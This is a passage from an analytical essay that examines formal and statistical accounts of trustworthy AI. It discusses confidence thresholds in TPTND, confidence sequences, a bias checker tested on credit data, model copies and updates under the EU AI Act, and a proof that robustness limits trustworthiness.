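Petrolo and colleagues describe trust₁ as a measure of "the reliability of a system with respect to a benchmark". They thereby concede a good deal to Ryan, who would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". If we replaced the word "Trust" with "Reliable" throughout TPTND and the joint models, every rule and truth condition would work as before, so Ryan could accept the whole system under the new name.

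Trust₂ goes beyond reliability, but the addition is in the observer. Baier looked for the addition in the good will of the person we trust, and Ryan in that person's motives or answerability. The dog trainer's attitude changes from one picture to the next while the classifier stays the same. She has no grievance against it when it mislabels the husky and just thinks it is wrong, as she might think of a thermometer that showed 40 degrees on a cold morning.

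Petrolo and colleagues also hold that agents who trust a system must perceive it as trustworthy, although they may perceive it that way and still not trust it. This is plausible for a classifier, but it does not fit all trust between people. Parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting something to go wrong, trust someone they do not yet consider trustworthy.

Mattia Petrolo is also one of the four philosophers who wrote *Keep Trusting*, which reserves "trustworthy AI" for the "ethically relevant and value-laden aspects" of how people design and use AI. A classifier with a good record could earn trust₁ even if it gave no explanations and nobody answered for its mistakes, but it would not be trustworthy in that paper's sense. Testers could partly meet this ethical standard by choosing outputs and benchmarks that reflect ethical demands, as D'Asaro and colleagues do with the share of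 women on a shortlist. It is harder to see how they could test for accountability, which is not an output that a program produces with some frequency.

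## How the threshold and the number of trials change the verdict

D'Asaro and colleagues call the threshold ε(n) "domain-specific", and Kubyshkina and Primiero leave it as an "external parameter" to be set for each application. They do not calculate how often the verdicts in their own examples would be wrong, but readers can do so with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of an outcome in n independent runs.

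### Three intervals for a single one

The simulated die showed a one only once in 18 throws, and Kubyshkina and Primiero concluded UTrust using the normal approximation, the formula given earlier for the coin. The upper end of its interval is 0.161, just below 1/6 (about 0.167). (The paper prints the lower end without its minus sign.) Two other standard 95% intervals, the exact and the Wilson, give the opposite verdict. Kubyshkina and Primiero use the exact interval for the CV program, but they apply neither to the die.

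| Type of interval | Result for 1 in 18 | Contains 1/6? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.050 to 0.161 | No | UTrust |
| Wilson | 0.010 to 0.258 | Yes | Trust |
| Exact | 0.001 to 0.273 | Yes | Trust |

The intervals differ in how they estimate chance variation. The normal approximation calculates it from the observed frequency f, as √(f(1 − f)/n), which is far too small when f is close to 0 or 1. After a single throw, every face has a frequency of either 0 or 1, so each interval shrinks to a point and the die gets UTrust for all six faces. The Wilson interval instead calculates the variation from each candidate probability p, and includes every p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of f.

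A fair die shows a given face at most once in 18 throws about 17% of the time, so the record is not unusual. The normal approximation would wrongly give a fair die UTrust for a given face about 18% of the time, although a 95% confidence level implies an error rate of only 5%. Across all six faces, a fair die would get UTrust for about one on average. With the Wilson or exact interval, the error rate is about 2% per face.

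Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the same warning about tests of language models. The normal approximation rests on the central limit theorem, which needs many independent samples, and they argue that these tests rarely have them. They found other frequentist methods and Bayesian intervals much more reliable.

The Wilson interval also fits the rules of TPTND better, because those rules compare the gap with a threshold that should not depend on the result of the test. In the die example, the normal approximation gives margins of 0.106 for ones, 0.172 for threes and 0.230 for fives, all for the same 18 throws. The Wilson interval contains the reference exactly when the gap is at most 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the reference. This limit is 0.172 for every face, so threes and ones get Trust and fives get UTrust.

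Since ε(n) is an external parameter, Kubyshkina and Primiero could keep their verdict on ones by choosing a stricter threshold, with ε(18) anywhere below 0.111. But a fair die would then fail on any given face at least a third of the time. Being able to choose the threshold is useful only if the tester also works out how often it will reject a good process.

### What ten places can show

The opposite mistake is to certify a bad process. Suppose the CV program really gives women 30% of the places, against the reference of 52%. The table shows how often it would receive the verdict Trust under the exact 95% interval. The percentages follow from the binomial distribution and are not in the paper by D'Asaro and colleagues.

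| Places filled | Numbers of women that earn Trust | Chance that the program earns Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 8 | 85% |
| 30 | 10 to 21 | 41% |
| 100 | 42 to 62 | under 1% |

A program that matches the reference perfectly, selecting 52% women, would earn Trust after ten places about 98% of the time, which is not much more than the 85% for a program that selects 30% women. If an employer initially thought she was equally likely to have either program, a verdict of Trust should raise her confidence that she has the better one from 50% to only 53%. A vendor who wants a certificate therefore has an incentive to offer a short test.

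The number of runs can also be misleading if the runs are not independent, another problem that Bowyer and colleagues find in tests of language models. Suppose the program is deterministic and the employer gives it the same pile of CVs three times. Three women in ten places become nine in 30, which changes the verdict from Trust to UTrust, although the employer has learned nothing new.

With very few runs, almost any program gets the verdict Trust under the exact interval. If the program has filled one place and chose a man, the interval for women runs from 0 to 0.975, so the program passes. In *A Typed Lambda-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs*, Genco and Primiero disagree, writing that after a single toss "one would hardly trust the coin to be fair". Their calculus uses a threshold that does not change with n. After one toss, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, which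 is 0.5 away from the frequency expected of a fair coin, so the coin fails.

They calculate how often a fair coin passes if the threshold is 1/4: 87.5% of the time with four tosses, 93% with eight and 96% with 12. They conclude that more tosses always help, but this is true only in the long run. With five tosses, the fair coin passes just 62.5% of the time, because only two or three heads give a proportion within 1/4 of one half.

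For their general definition of confidence in a program, Genco and Primiero set the threshold at 1/20 because 0.05 is a standard significance level in statistics. But a significance level is the probability of rejecting a good process, whereas their threshold is a distance between frequencies. With a threshold of 0.05, a fair coin fails about 75% of the time after ten tosses, 27% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. A fixed threshold therefore becomes easier for a fair coin to meet as the number of tosses grows, but a coin that lands heads 53% of the time will also pass once the record is long enough. A tester may want this if a difference of three percentage points does not matter to her.

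Equivalence testing combines this tolerance with a controlled error rate. The tester first decides how large a difference is acceptable, say ten percentage points either way. She then assumes that the program's true probability lies outside that range, and gives Trust only if the record lets her reject that assumption. To do this, she calculates a 90% interval and checks that all of it lies between 0.42 and 0.62. A program whose probability is outside the range has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

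This test is much more demanding. With ten places, no record can pass, because even five women in ten gives an interval from 0.22 to 0.78. With 100 places, a record passes only with 51, 52 or 53 women, and a program that truly selects 52% women would pass about 24% of the time. With 300 places, a record passes with any number from 141 to 171, and the same program would pass about 93% of the time.

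The rule that introduces Trust can express such a test, because ε(n) may be any function of n. With the usual approximation, the tester sets

ε(n) = 0.10 − 1.645 × √(0.52 × 0.48/n).

This threshold grows with n, whereas a 95% margin shrinks. It is about 0.018 for 100 places and 0.053 for 300. For ten places it is negative, so no gap is small enough to yield Trust. D'Asaro and colleagues can partly answer the objection, since they leave the threshold open. But their rule for UTrust uses the same ε(n), so every record of ten places would yield UTrust, even though ten places are too few to count against the program. The tester needs a second threshold for UTrust and a third outcome for inconclusive records. Kubyshkina and Primiero say that their two verdicts are not exhaustive, which leaves room for a third, but their truth conditions also use one threshold for both.

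### A classifier that is too good

D'Asaro and colleagues suggest using TPTND to check how far to trust "a classifier to produce the correct output". If a hospital requires a classifier to be right 90% of the time and it is right in 990 of 1,000 test runs, the gap is 0.09. The 95% margin for 1,000 runs is about 0.019, so the classifier gets UTrust even though it exceeds the requirement. It would also get UTrust with 920 correct answers, because the gap would be 0.02.

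A larger threshold does not solve the problem. Any ε(1,000) that accepts 99% also accepts 81%, because the two are equally far from 90%. The hospital needs a one-sided threshold, which replaces |a − f| ≤ ε(n) with

a − f ≤ ε(n).

Only a shortfall then counts against the classifier. Users of TPTND can achieve the same effect without changing the rule by setting the reference to 1, meaning that the classifier ought always to be right, and the threshold to, say, 0.10. Every frequency from 0.90 upwards then earns Trust, because no frequency can exceed 1. The threshold is now the largest shortfall the hospital will tolerate, and the hospital has to add a further margin if it wants to allow for chance.

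For other outputs, the two-sided rule is right. A casino would object to dice biased in its customers' favour, and the customers would object to dice biased in the casino's. A shortlist with 90% women may be unfair to men. Surprisingly good results can also indicate a problem. A classifier that its developers expected to be right 90% of the time may reach 99% because it has learned to use the hospital's name on the scans, or because the test cases were already in its training data. Reliability means behaving "as expected or required". A two-sided threshold tests whether a process behaves as the reference predicts, while a one-sided threshold tests whether it meets a required minimum.

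A one-sided threshold can be as lenient as a two-sided one when the record is short. To get evidence that the classifier meets the minimum, the hospital should check whether a classifier that is right exactly 90% of the time could easily have produced the same record. Such a classifier has a 0.9ⁿ chance of making no mistakes in n runs, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. So the hospital needs at least 29 runs, all correct, to show at the 5% level that the classifier is right more than 90% of the time. For 99%, it needs at least 299 runs, all correct.

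One-sided thresholds also remove the counterexample to the preservation theorem, in which two programs that were always correct received Trust separately but UTrust as a pair. The theorem still fails, however, if two programs should each be right 90% of the time but are right only 75% of the time. Each shortfall is within a threshold of 0.15. The pair should be right 81% of the time, but its calculated frequency is about 56%, a shortfall of about 0.25, which exceeds the threshold.

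### Checking again and again

So far, the tester has fixed the number of runs in advance and checked once. In practice, she may check the record, run more tests and check again. D'Asaro and colleagues do this with the die that gets UTrust after five fives in ten throws and Trust after eight fives in 30.

A fair die would show five or more fives in ten throws only about 1.5% of the time, so the first verdict was reasonable. But a seller who dislikes such a verdict can keep throwing until it changes, and a critic can do the same with a verdict of Trust. If a critic tests a fair die in ten large, equal batches and checks one face after each batch, the chance of at least one UTrust verdict is roughly 19%.

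D'Asaro and colleagues acknowledge that a trustworthy process can get UTrust by chance and an untrustworthy one can get Trust, but say that longer records make both errors arbitrarily unlikely. With a 95% interval, that is true only of wrongly giving Trust. A fair die has about a 5% chance of getting UTrust at any check, whether after 1,000 throws or a million, because the margin shrinks as fast as the chance variation.

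In an endless run, even a fair die is certain to fail. The reason is the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a frequency strays from the underlying probability. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) states it as a limit, which for the frequency fₙ of an output with probability p becomes

limsup |fₙ − p| / √(2p(1 − p) × ln ln n / n) = 1.

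Measured in standard errors, the gap comes close to √(2 ln ln n) infinitely often. This quantity grows extremely slowly, from about 2.0 for 1,000 throws to 2.3 for a million and 2.6 for a trillion. But it has no upper limit, so the gap will exceed the 1.96 standard errors of a 95% interval again and again. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) concludes more generally that no bound with a constant level can remain valid at all times.

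This creates a problem for the operator K, which requires Trust to hold in every later test. If ε(n) is a 95% margin, K(Trust) is false for a fair die in an endless run, because some later record will yield UTrust. K(UTrust) is also false, because the frequency always returns to the permitted range. The simplified die that shows 1 to 6 in turn does satisfy K(Trust), but only because its throws are not random.

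A fixed threshold could avoid the problem. The frequency of ones for a fair die will eventually come within 0.05 of 1/6 and stay there, so K(Trust) will be true from some point on. But it will also eventually be true of a die that shows a one 20% of the time.

Confidence sequences solve the problem without this tolerance. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, and it has become popular with companies that test changes to their websites and watch the results as visitors arrive. The 95% of an ordinary interval applies to a single check that the tester fixes in advance. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of intervals that satisfies

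P(for all n ≥ 1, the nth interval contains the true value) ≥ 0.95.

As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, the difference is that "for all n" is inside the probability statement. The 5% then covers all the checks together, so the tester may stop at any point, for any reason.

Howard and colleagues give an explicit formula for observations that vary no more widely than a standard normal variable. An output that either appears or does not needs only half the margin, which gives, for a 95% sequence,

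f ± 0.85 × √((ln ln(2n) + 3.84)/n).

The term ln ln(2n) makes the margin shrink at the rate given by the law of the iterated logarithm. The margin is about 0.60 for ten runs, 0.36 for 30, 0.20 for 100 and 0.065 for 1,000. The die with five fives in ten throws now gets Trust at both checks, so its verdict no longer changes.

Real faults take longer to find with the wider margin. The CV program with seven women in 30 places also keeps its Trust verdict, because its gap of 0.29 is within that margin. If the program selects 30% women, its expected gap of 0.22 exceeds an ordinary 95% margin after about 20 places, but exceeds the wider margin only after about 80. Howard and colleagues recommend the formula only when a simple expression is essential. Another of their methods, which needs a computer, keeps the intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes.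 But a tester whose intervals are twice as wide still needs about four times as many runs for the same precision.

No method can give the narrowest intervals at every stage. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* explains that a confidence sequence with tighter intervals late in the test must have looser ones early on, because the total chance of error is limited. *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) reports that methods with the best long-run rate usually give wider intervals for small samples. An employer who expects to test between 30 and 300 places can choose a sequence that is tight over that range.

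Kubyshkina and Primiero could adopt such a threshold without changing their truth conditions, because the margin depends only on n. For a fair die, there would then be at least a 95% chance that Trust for ones holds at every check, which makes K(Trust) true from the first throw. For a loaded die, K(Trust) would be false, because the margin shrinks to zero and the difference between the observed frequency and the reference eventually exceeds it. The tester could also treat the first UTrust as final, even if a later interval includes the reference again, since a fair die has at most a 5% chance of ever receiving one. She could not treat any Trust verdict as final, because a biased coin can pass as fair for a long time. One that lands heads 51% of the time would typically do so for tens of thousands of tosses.

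## Checking real classifiers, their copies and their later versions

A threshold and a number of runs determine which records receive the verdict Trust, but TPTND cannot check whether a record is correct. Writing the test in the same formal language as the program is one way to reduce the risk of a false record.

### A test written as a program

Genco and Primiero do this with a typed lambda-calculus, a minimal programming language in which every program is a term. Running a program means rewriting its term step by step according to fixed rules. A larger term can therefore run the program, collect its outputs and check them, whereas TPTND only describes the program.

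The calculus needs three special constructions for this:

- {p₁t₁, …, pₙtₙ} is a random choice, which turns into t₁ with probability p₁, into t₂ with probability p₂, and so on.
- ↻ₙ t makes n copies of the program t, so that each copy can run separately.
- Trust? compares the frequencies in a list of outputs with a reference distribution. It turns into True if the largest gap for any output is within the threshold, and otherwise into False.

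Suppose a coin lands heads (h) with probability ⅔ and tails (t) with probability ⅓. We test whether it is fair, using two tosses and a threshold of ¼. The term is Trust? ↻₂ {⅔ h, ⅓ t}, and one possible run goes as follows.

1. ↻₂ copies the coin, which gives Trust? ⟨{⅔ h, ⅓ t}, {⅔ h, ⅓ t}⟩.
2. The first copy turns into h, with probability ⅔. The term is now Trust? ⟨h, {⅔ h, ⅓ t}⟩.
3. The second copy turns into t, with probability ⅓, which leaves Trust? ⟨h, t⟩.
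4. Heads and tails each have a frequency of ½, exactly as for a fair coin, so the term turns into True.

Two heads or two tails would have left a gap of ½ and produced False. The test therefore produces True with probability 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9, compared with ½ for a fair coin. In TPTND the same record always gives the same verdict, whereas this term can produce True on one run and False on another.

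↻₂ has to copy the coin before the coin lands. Otherwise the list would contain the same result twice, just as a deterministic program returns the same shortlist each time an employer submits the same pile of CVs. Genco and Primiero fix the order of rewriting to prevent this. They also prove that every typed term reaches a result in finitely many steps, so no test can run for ever. This guarantee rules out recursive definitions, which some similar calculi allow.

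"Typed" means that every term has a type, which specifies the kind of result to expect. The type of a test's result includes the reference and the threshold, so nobody can obtain True without stating both. But the type leaves out the number of runs, so a True from two tosses looks the same as a True from 2,000.

Types also determine how the tester groups outputs. Suppose each even face of a die comes up 20% of the time and each odd face about 13.3%. Each face is about 3.3 percentage points from its reference of 1/6, so with a threshold of 5 points the die will pass in the long run. If the types are "even" and "odd" instead, the gap is 10 points and the die will fail. Genco and Primiero call the largest gap for a single output the "total variation distance". Statisticians use that name for the largest gap over any group of outputs, which is 10 points for this die with either set of types,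 so it would fail both ways.

Since the program is a term, we can also calculate its exact probabilities without running it, by drawing a tree of its possible outcomes. In one example, two branches give heads directly, with probabilities 1/8 and 2/8. A third branch, with probability 2/8, leads to a further choice that gives heads half the time. The total probability of heads is therefore 1/8 + 2/8 + 1/8 = ½.

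But anyone who can draw this tree doesn't need to test the coin by tossing it. Testing matters most for opaque programs, whose terms nobody can write down. Genco and Primiero leave the question of how the calculus should represent such programs to later work. They expect no serious obstacle, because ↻ and Trust? use only a program's outputs.

### A bias checker and a thousand borrowers

BRIO, a University of Milan research project whose name stands for Bias, Risk and Opacity in AI, developed an open-source bias checker for opaque classifiers with the company Alkemy. *BRIOxAlkemy* (Coraglia, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool, which applies the TPTND approach. The user supplies a table of people with the label the classifier gave each of them, and names the sensitive features, such as gender or age. The checker does not examine the classifier's internal workings.

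It can compare the labels with an ideal distribution that the user supplies, for example one in which every age group is equally likely to get a loan. For this it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Primiero and D'Asaro did. It can also compare two groups with each other, which requires a measure that treats them symmetrically. If P and Q are the distributions of labels for the two groups and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

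½ × KL(P ‖ M) + ½ × KL(Q ‖ M).

The divergence runs from 0 to 1, but even serious differences give small values. If a lender's program approves 70% of men and 60% of women, the divergence is about 0.008. If it approves only 50% of women, the divergence rises to about 0.03.

The checker reports a possible violation when the divergence exceeds a threshold. Users can set the threshold or let the software calculate one. The calculated threshold is stricter for larger groups and for features that divide people into more groups, and it also depends on whether the user asks for high or low rigour. Unlike a 95% margin, it has no stated error rate.

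A second check tests whether another factor explains the difference. Suppose the program approves 80% of applicants with savings and 40% of those without, whatever their gender, and that 75% of men but only 50% of women have savings. It will approve 70% of men and 60% of women, but the difference disappears when the checker compares men and women who have savings, or men and women who don't. This excuses the program only if savings are a fair criterion, which the user has to judge.

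Coraglia, Genco and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool*, tried the checker on the German Credit Dataset, a standard set of records on 1,000 borrowers that shows who defaulted. They built a model that gives each borrower a score and labels those with at least 550 points "good". They ran the checker once on the model's labels and once on the actual defaults, to find out whether the model was more discriminatory than the data.

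The checker combines the violations it finds for a feature into a "hazard value". A violation adds more to this value if it affects more people or exceeds its threshold by more. The overall risk is an average over the tests.

| Feature | Hazard in the default records | Hazard in the model's labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.00165 | 0.00226 | +37% |
| Age | 0.00617 | 0.00946 | +53% |
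| Nationality | 0.01054 | 0.00720 | −32% |
| Overall risk | 0.00566 | 0.00584 | +3% |

Coraglia and colleagues conclude that the model is "sufficiently fair", since its overall risk is barely higher than that of the data. But the rows above the total show that the model considerably increased the hazard for gender and age. The overall figure hardly moved because the hazard for nationality fell by about as much. A young woman whom the model refuses gains nothing from its better treatment of foreign workers. The nationality figure is also the least dependable, because some subgroups were empty and the checker could not properly test for innocent explanations.

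The comparison with the default records has the same weakness as a reference taken from past hiring. If women defaulted more often because lenders had charged them more, a model that reproduced the difference would pass. An applicant also cannot learn from the hazard values how many percentage points separate her group from another, which she would need to know to complain.

The cut-off of 550 was also a choice. Coraglia and colleagues calculated the lender's profit and the added fairness risk at a range of cut-offs, and found that about 620 balanced the two well. A bank that moved its cut-off from 550 to 620 would be using a different classifier from the one in the table, although the scores would be the same.

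### When a copy inherits the verdict

Lenders often train several versions of one model, or retrain it for a local branch. Ceragioli and Primiero call such systems copies. A copy differs from its original in either its learning algorithm or its training data. Testing every copy from scratch takes a lot of work, so they ask when a copy preserves the trustworthiness of its original.

They define four relations, some of which depend on which outputs the user considers relevant. In their example, a program estimates how severe a patient's hepatitis is, and the relevant outputs are "moderate", "major" and "extreme".

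- A copy is Justifiably Trustworthy if it gives every output the same probability as the original.
- It is Equally Trustworthy if it gives every relevant output the same probability.
- It is Weakly Trustworthy if it gives every relevant output at least the original's probability, and the same outputs are possible in both systems.
- It is Almost Trustworthy if it gives every relevant output at least the original's probability, even if some outputs are possible in only one of the systems.

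A Justifiably Trustworthy copy also satisfies the other three definitions, and every Equally or Weakly Trustworthy copy is also Almost Trustworthy. If the user considers all the outputs relevant, the four definitions are equivalent, because the probabilities add up to 100% and none can rise without another falling.

Ceragioli and Primiero give no figures for the hepatitis program, so we supply our own for one kind of patient. The reference is the share of these patients who turn out to have each grade of the disease, and the threshold is five percentage points.

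| Output | Reference | Original | Equally Trustworthy copy | Weakly Trustworthy copy | Almost Trustworthy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 52% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Minor | 20% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Moderate | 13% | 15% | 15% | 22% | 26% |
| Major | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Extreme | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 8% |

The original is never more than two points from the reference, so its verdict is Trust for every output. A Justifiably Trustworthy copy would have the same figures and so the same verdicts. The Equally Trustworthy copy still gets Trust for the three relevant outputs, but not for "absent" or "minor". The other two copies don't get it even for "moderate", where they are 9 and 13 points too high.

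The result is different if the hospital uses a one-sided threshold, which counts only a shortfall against the program. The shortfall is a − f for the original and a − g for the copy, where a is the reference probability of a relevant output, and f and g are the original's and the copy's probabilities of producing it. Since g is at least f, the copy's shortfall is no larger than the original's, which is already within the threshold. Weakly and Almost Trustworthy copies therefore always keep a one-sided verdict on the relevant outputs. That suits a hospital whose main fear is missing a serious case, and Ceragioli and Primiero describe the idea as a precautionary principle.

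The definitions are meant for a copy that slightly overestimates serious disease, but they do not limit the overestimate. A copy that gave this patient a 0% chance of minor hepatitis or none, and an 85% chance of a moderate case, would still be Almost Trustworthy. If it assessed all patients this way, it would send everyone for further tests.

Repeated copying can produce the same result gradually. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two identical originals can start two endless lines of Almost Trustworthy copies that never agree again. Their construction moves probability to a relevant output at each step. The original gave the three serious outputs 30% between them. Suppose each copy in one line moves half of the probability remaining on "absent" and "minor" to "moderate", while each copy in the other line moves a third. After three copies, the first line gives the serious outputs about 91%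 and the second about 79%. Each copy is Almost Trustworthy with respect to its predecessor and, since the relation is transitive, to the original as well.

Requiring equal probabilities avoids this drift, but testing can't confirm that they are equal, since any finite number of runs leaves some differences too small to detect. A tester would have to allow some tolerance, and small differences could then add up from copy to copy. The relations also apply to one kind of patient at a time, so a copy inherits a verdict on the whole program only if it satisfies the relation for every kind of patient the verdict covers.

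A "trustworthy copy" is a faithful copy, at least in the two stricter cases. In another of the paper's examples, a lender's first model performs well but discriminates against some ethnic subgroups. A Justifiably Trustworthy copy would discriminate in exactly the same way. The relation preserves a good verdict only because it preserves all of the original's behaviour, including anything the original test missed.

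### The same patient after an update

An update is in effect a copy that replaces its original. Suppose the maker of the hepatitis program has retrained it on newer records, and the Weakly Trustworthy copy in the table is this year's version. Last year the program gave our patient a 30% chance of moderate or worse disease, and this year it gives 45%. A doctor who refers patients to a specialist when their risk is above 40% will now refer this one. If she investigates and still cannot explain why the figure rose, she faces what Joshua Hatherley calls update opacity.

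Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways this can happen. The maker may never have recorded what changed, or may have recorded it in documents that the doctor has no time to find during a clinic, or in terms too technical for her to use. They worry most that the doctor, having learned from experience when to believe the old version, may not change her habits when the program changes.

An update that improves overall accuracy can therefore still cause harm. Suppose the old version was right in 900 of 1,000 test cases and the new one is right in 910. The new version may have corrected 50 old errors and introduced 40 new ones, in cases where doctors had learned to rely on the program. A test that compares only overall frequencies would show just the small gain. Hatherley suggests limiting updates so that a program keeps behaving as before where continuity matters. An update that was Justifiably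 Trustworthy for every patient would leave nothing to explain, but its predictions would be no better than before.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider can then attach the CE mark, a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Ferrario and Hatherley explain as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. American regulators have a similar arrangement for medical software, in which the maker sets out in advance what it may change and how.

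If the maker of the hepatitis program announced from the start that it would retrain the program every year, last year's certificate covers this year's version, provided that version still meets the requirements. The certificate stays legally valid even though the doctor's understanding of the program is out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the Act is too coarse to deal with this problem, because many permitted changes affect how people should use a system.

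Telling doctors about every change would overwhelm them, and stopping all updates would let the program fall behind as patients and treatments change. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose disclosing only changes that exceed a threshold of relevance for the people concerned. A hospital applying such a rule should compare each version with the last one its doctors were told about. If it compares each version only with the one before and announces changes of ten points or more, five updates that each raise a patient's figure by three points will go unannounced, even though they raise it by fifteen points in total.

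### Whether it is still the same system

The Act's rule assumes that a retrained program can still be the system that passed the assessment. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one at a time. If an object stays the same only as long as its parts do, every retraining creates a new system that the original certificate does not cover.

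In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) rejects this answer because AI systems by their nature need retraining. He gives each system a trustworthiness profile, which lists the capabilities it must maintain and how well it maintains them. Two systems are the same, as systems of a certain kind, if they perform the same technical function and meet the same trustworthiness criteria at compatible levels. This test of sameness applies both to two systems at one time and to one system at different times.

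The hepatitis program's function is to estimate severity. Its criteria might be that it catches at least 90% of serious cases, does so equally well for men and women, and gives doctors reasons they can follow. If last year's version caught 94% and this year's catches 93%, with no other relevant change, it is plausibly the same system and the certificate still applies. If this year's version catches only 70%, it is a different system, even if the maker changed only one line of code.

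"Compatible" cannot mean "within two points", because identity is transitive. If the first version is the same system as the second, and the second is the same as the third, the first must be the same as the third. Versions that catch 94%, 92.5% and 91% would break this rule, because each is within two points of the next but the first and last are three points apart. Fixed bands would solve the problem. With a band from 90% to 95%, all three versions are the same system. But versions that catch 90.1% and 89.9% would then be different systems, although no doctor would notice the difference.

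The criterion also does not remove the need for testing. To find out whether the certificate still applies, the hospital has to measure the new version against every item in the profile, which amounts to assessing it again. But the profile specifies what to measure, and the maker may change anything else.

The criterion also doesn't include who made the system. A rival's program with the same function, criteria and levels would count as the same system as the certified one, but no regulator would let the rival use the certificate. Ferrario is concerned with technological identity, under which systems with different physical make-ups can be identical as systems of a kind. A certificate usually also names a company that is responsible for the product.

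Like the official lists, the profile requires more than accuracy but does not require a motive. However, this account makes the profile part of a system's identity. If the hepatitis program falls far enough below its required levels, then, oddly, the trustworthy system ceases to exist rather than becoming untrustworthy, whereas we can say that a friend used to be trustworthy and no longer is. A hospital that complains that its program has got worse would have to say instead that the maker replaced it with an inferior one, though the complaint is against the maker either way.

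## Hornischer's proof that robustness limits trustworthiness

A program can have an excellent test record and still change its output when somebody alters the input slightly. A small sticker on a stop sign can make an image classifier label it a speed limit sign. The EU's expert group made robustness one of its three conditions for trustworthy AI. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, the Munich philosopher Levin Hornischer (2026) proves that this condition is hard to combine with others that seem just as reasonable.

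Hornischer uses T for the set of a system's trustworthy behaviours without defining trustworthiness, and derives what follows from principles that any definition should satisfy. Even Ryan could accept the principles about T, because on his view T is empty, so they hold trivially.

### A digit classifier and similar images

The main example is a program that labels images of handwritten digits. The notation M, s ⊨ φ means "on input s, the model M shows behaviour φ". The simplest behaviour is assigning a label, so p₇ means that the model labels the image as a 7, and ¬p₇ means only that it does not. These formulas describe what an outsider can observe. Unlike the logics used for Ana and her delivery robot, this one does not attribute beliefs to the program.

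The box operator expresses robustness. □φ is true on an input if the model shows φ on all sufficiently similar inputs. For example, an image can be treated as a list of grey values, one per pixel, and two images count as similar if the distance between their lists is less than a fixed number ε, such as 0.1. Unlike the threshold in TPTND, which is a gap between frequencies, ε is a distance between inputs.

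The diamond, ◇φ, is short for ¬□¬φ and means that the model shows φ on at least one similar input. If ◇p₇ is true on an image that the model labels as a 1, a small change to the image can make the model label it as a 7.

A behaviour is robust for the model as a whole if φ → □φ is true on every realistic image, which excludes images of random dots.

### Twenty small steps

The simpler of Hornischer's two theorems assumes that we can change any realistic image gradually into any other, passing only through realistic images. It also assumes that every trustworthy behaviour is robust, where two images count as "similar" if they are closer than some fixed ε. It follows that the only trustworthy behaviours are those the model shows on every input or on none.

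We can prove a version of this with numbers from 0 to 1 in place of images. Suppose the number measures the bar at the top of the digit, so that 0 represents a plain digit 1 and 1 represents a clear digit 7. Let ε be 0.1, and suppose labelling an input as a 7 is trustworthy behaviour.

1. The model labels the clear 7, at 1, as a 7.
2. Since trustworthy behaviour is robust, the model gives the same label to every input closer than 0.1 to that one, including 0.95.
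3. The label at 0.95 must be robust too, so the model also labels 0.90 as a 7.
4. After 20 such steps we reach 0, so the model labels the plain 1 as a 7.

The same reasoning works between any two inputs, so if the model labels any input as a 7, it labels every input as a 7.

A useful classifier has to change its label at some point between inputs. If it labels everything above 0.6 as a 7, that label is not robust for inputs between 0.6 and 0.7, because each of them is less than 0.1 away from an input with a different label. For example, the model labels 0.65 as a 7 but 0.58 as a 1.

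The argument needs only a chain of similar inputs, not a continuous line. The credit-scoring model with a cut-off of 550 points has the same problem if we count scores one point apart as similar, because it labels a score of 550 "good" but not 549.

Engineers already knew much of this. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, observe that only a degenerate classifier can be robust at every point. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use standard software to train a classifier on five numbers. The numbers 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to one class, and 0.7 and 1 to the other. The classifier gets all five right, but its cut-off is about 0.695, so lowering the input 0.7 by 0.006 changes the predicted class. Hornischer adds the link to trustworthiness and a more general theorem.

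### A cold morning

Hornischer compares the step-by-step proof to Timothy Williamson's argument about self-knowledge. Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. Feeling cold seems to be luminous, but *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan 2013) sets out the argument that it is not. A woman wakes up freezing at dawn and warms up until she feels hot at noon, so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. If feeling cold is luminous, she knows at dawn that she feels cold. Williamson holds that if she knows this at one moment, she must still feel cold a millisecond later. Since feeling cold is assumed to be luminous, she knows it at that later moment too, and the same step repeats until noon, when she would have to feel both cold and hot.

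Williamson concludes that feeling cold is not luminous. He exempts trivial conditions, such as those that always or never hold, much as Hornischer's theorem does not cover behaviour that the model shows on every input or on none.

Critics of Williamson mostly attack the step from one millisecond to the next. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that the argument assumes that feeling cold and one's beliefs about it can diverge radically, even after ideal reflection. This objection does not apply to Hornischer's proof, because the step from one input to the next follows from the definition of □, so a critic has to question whether trustworthy behaviour must be robust.

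Hornischer supports that premise with the "safety" condition on knowledge, by which we know something only if we would not have been wrong in similar cases. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right does not know the time, because they would have been wrong had they looked a minute earlier. Pritchard similarly requires that a trustworthy parachute could not easily have failed.

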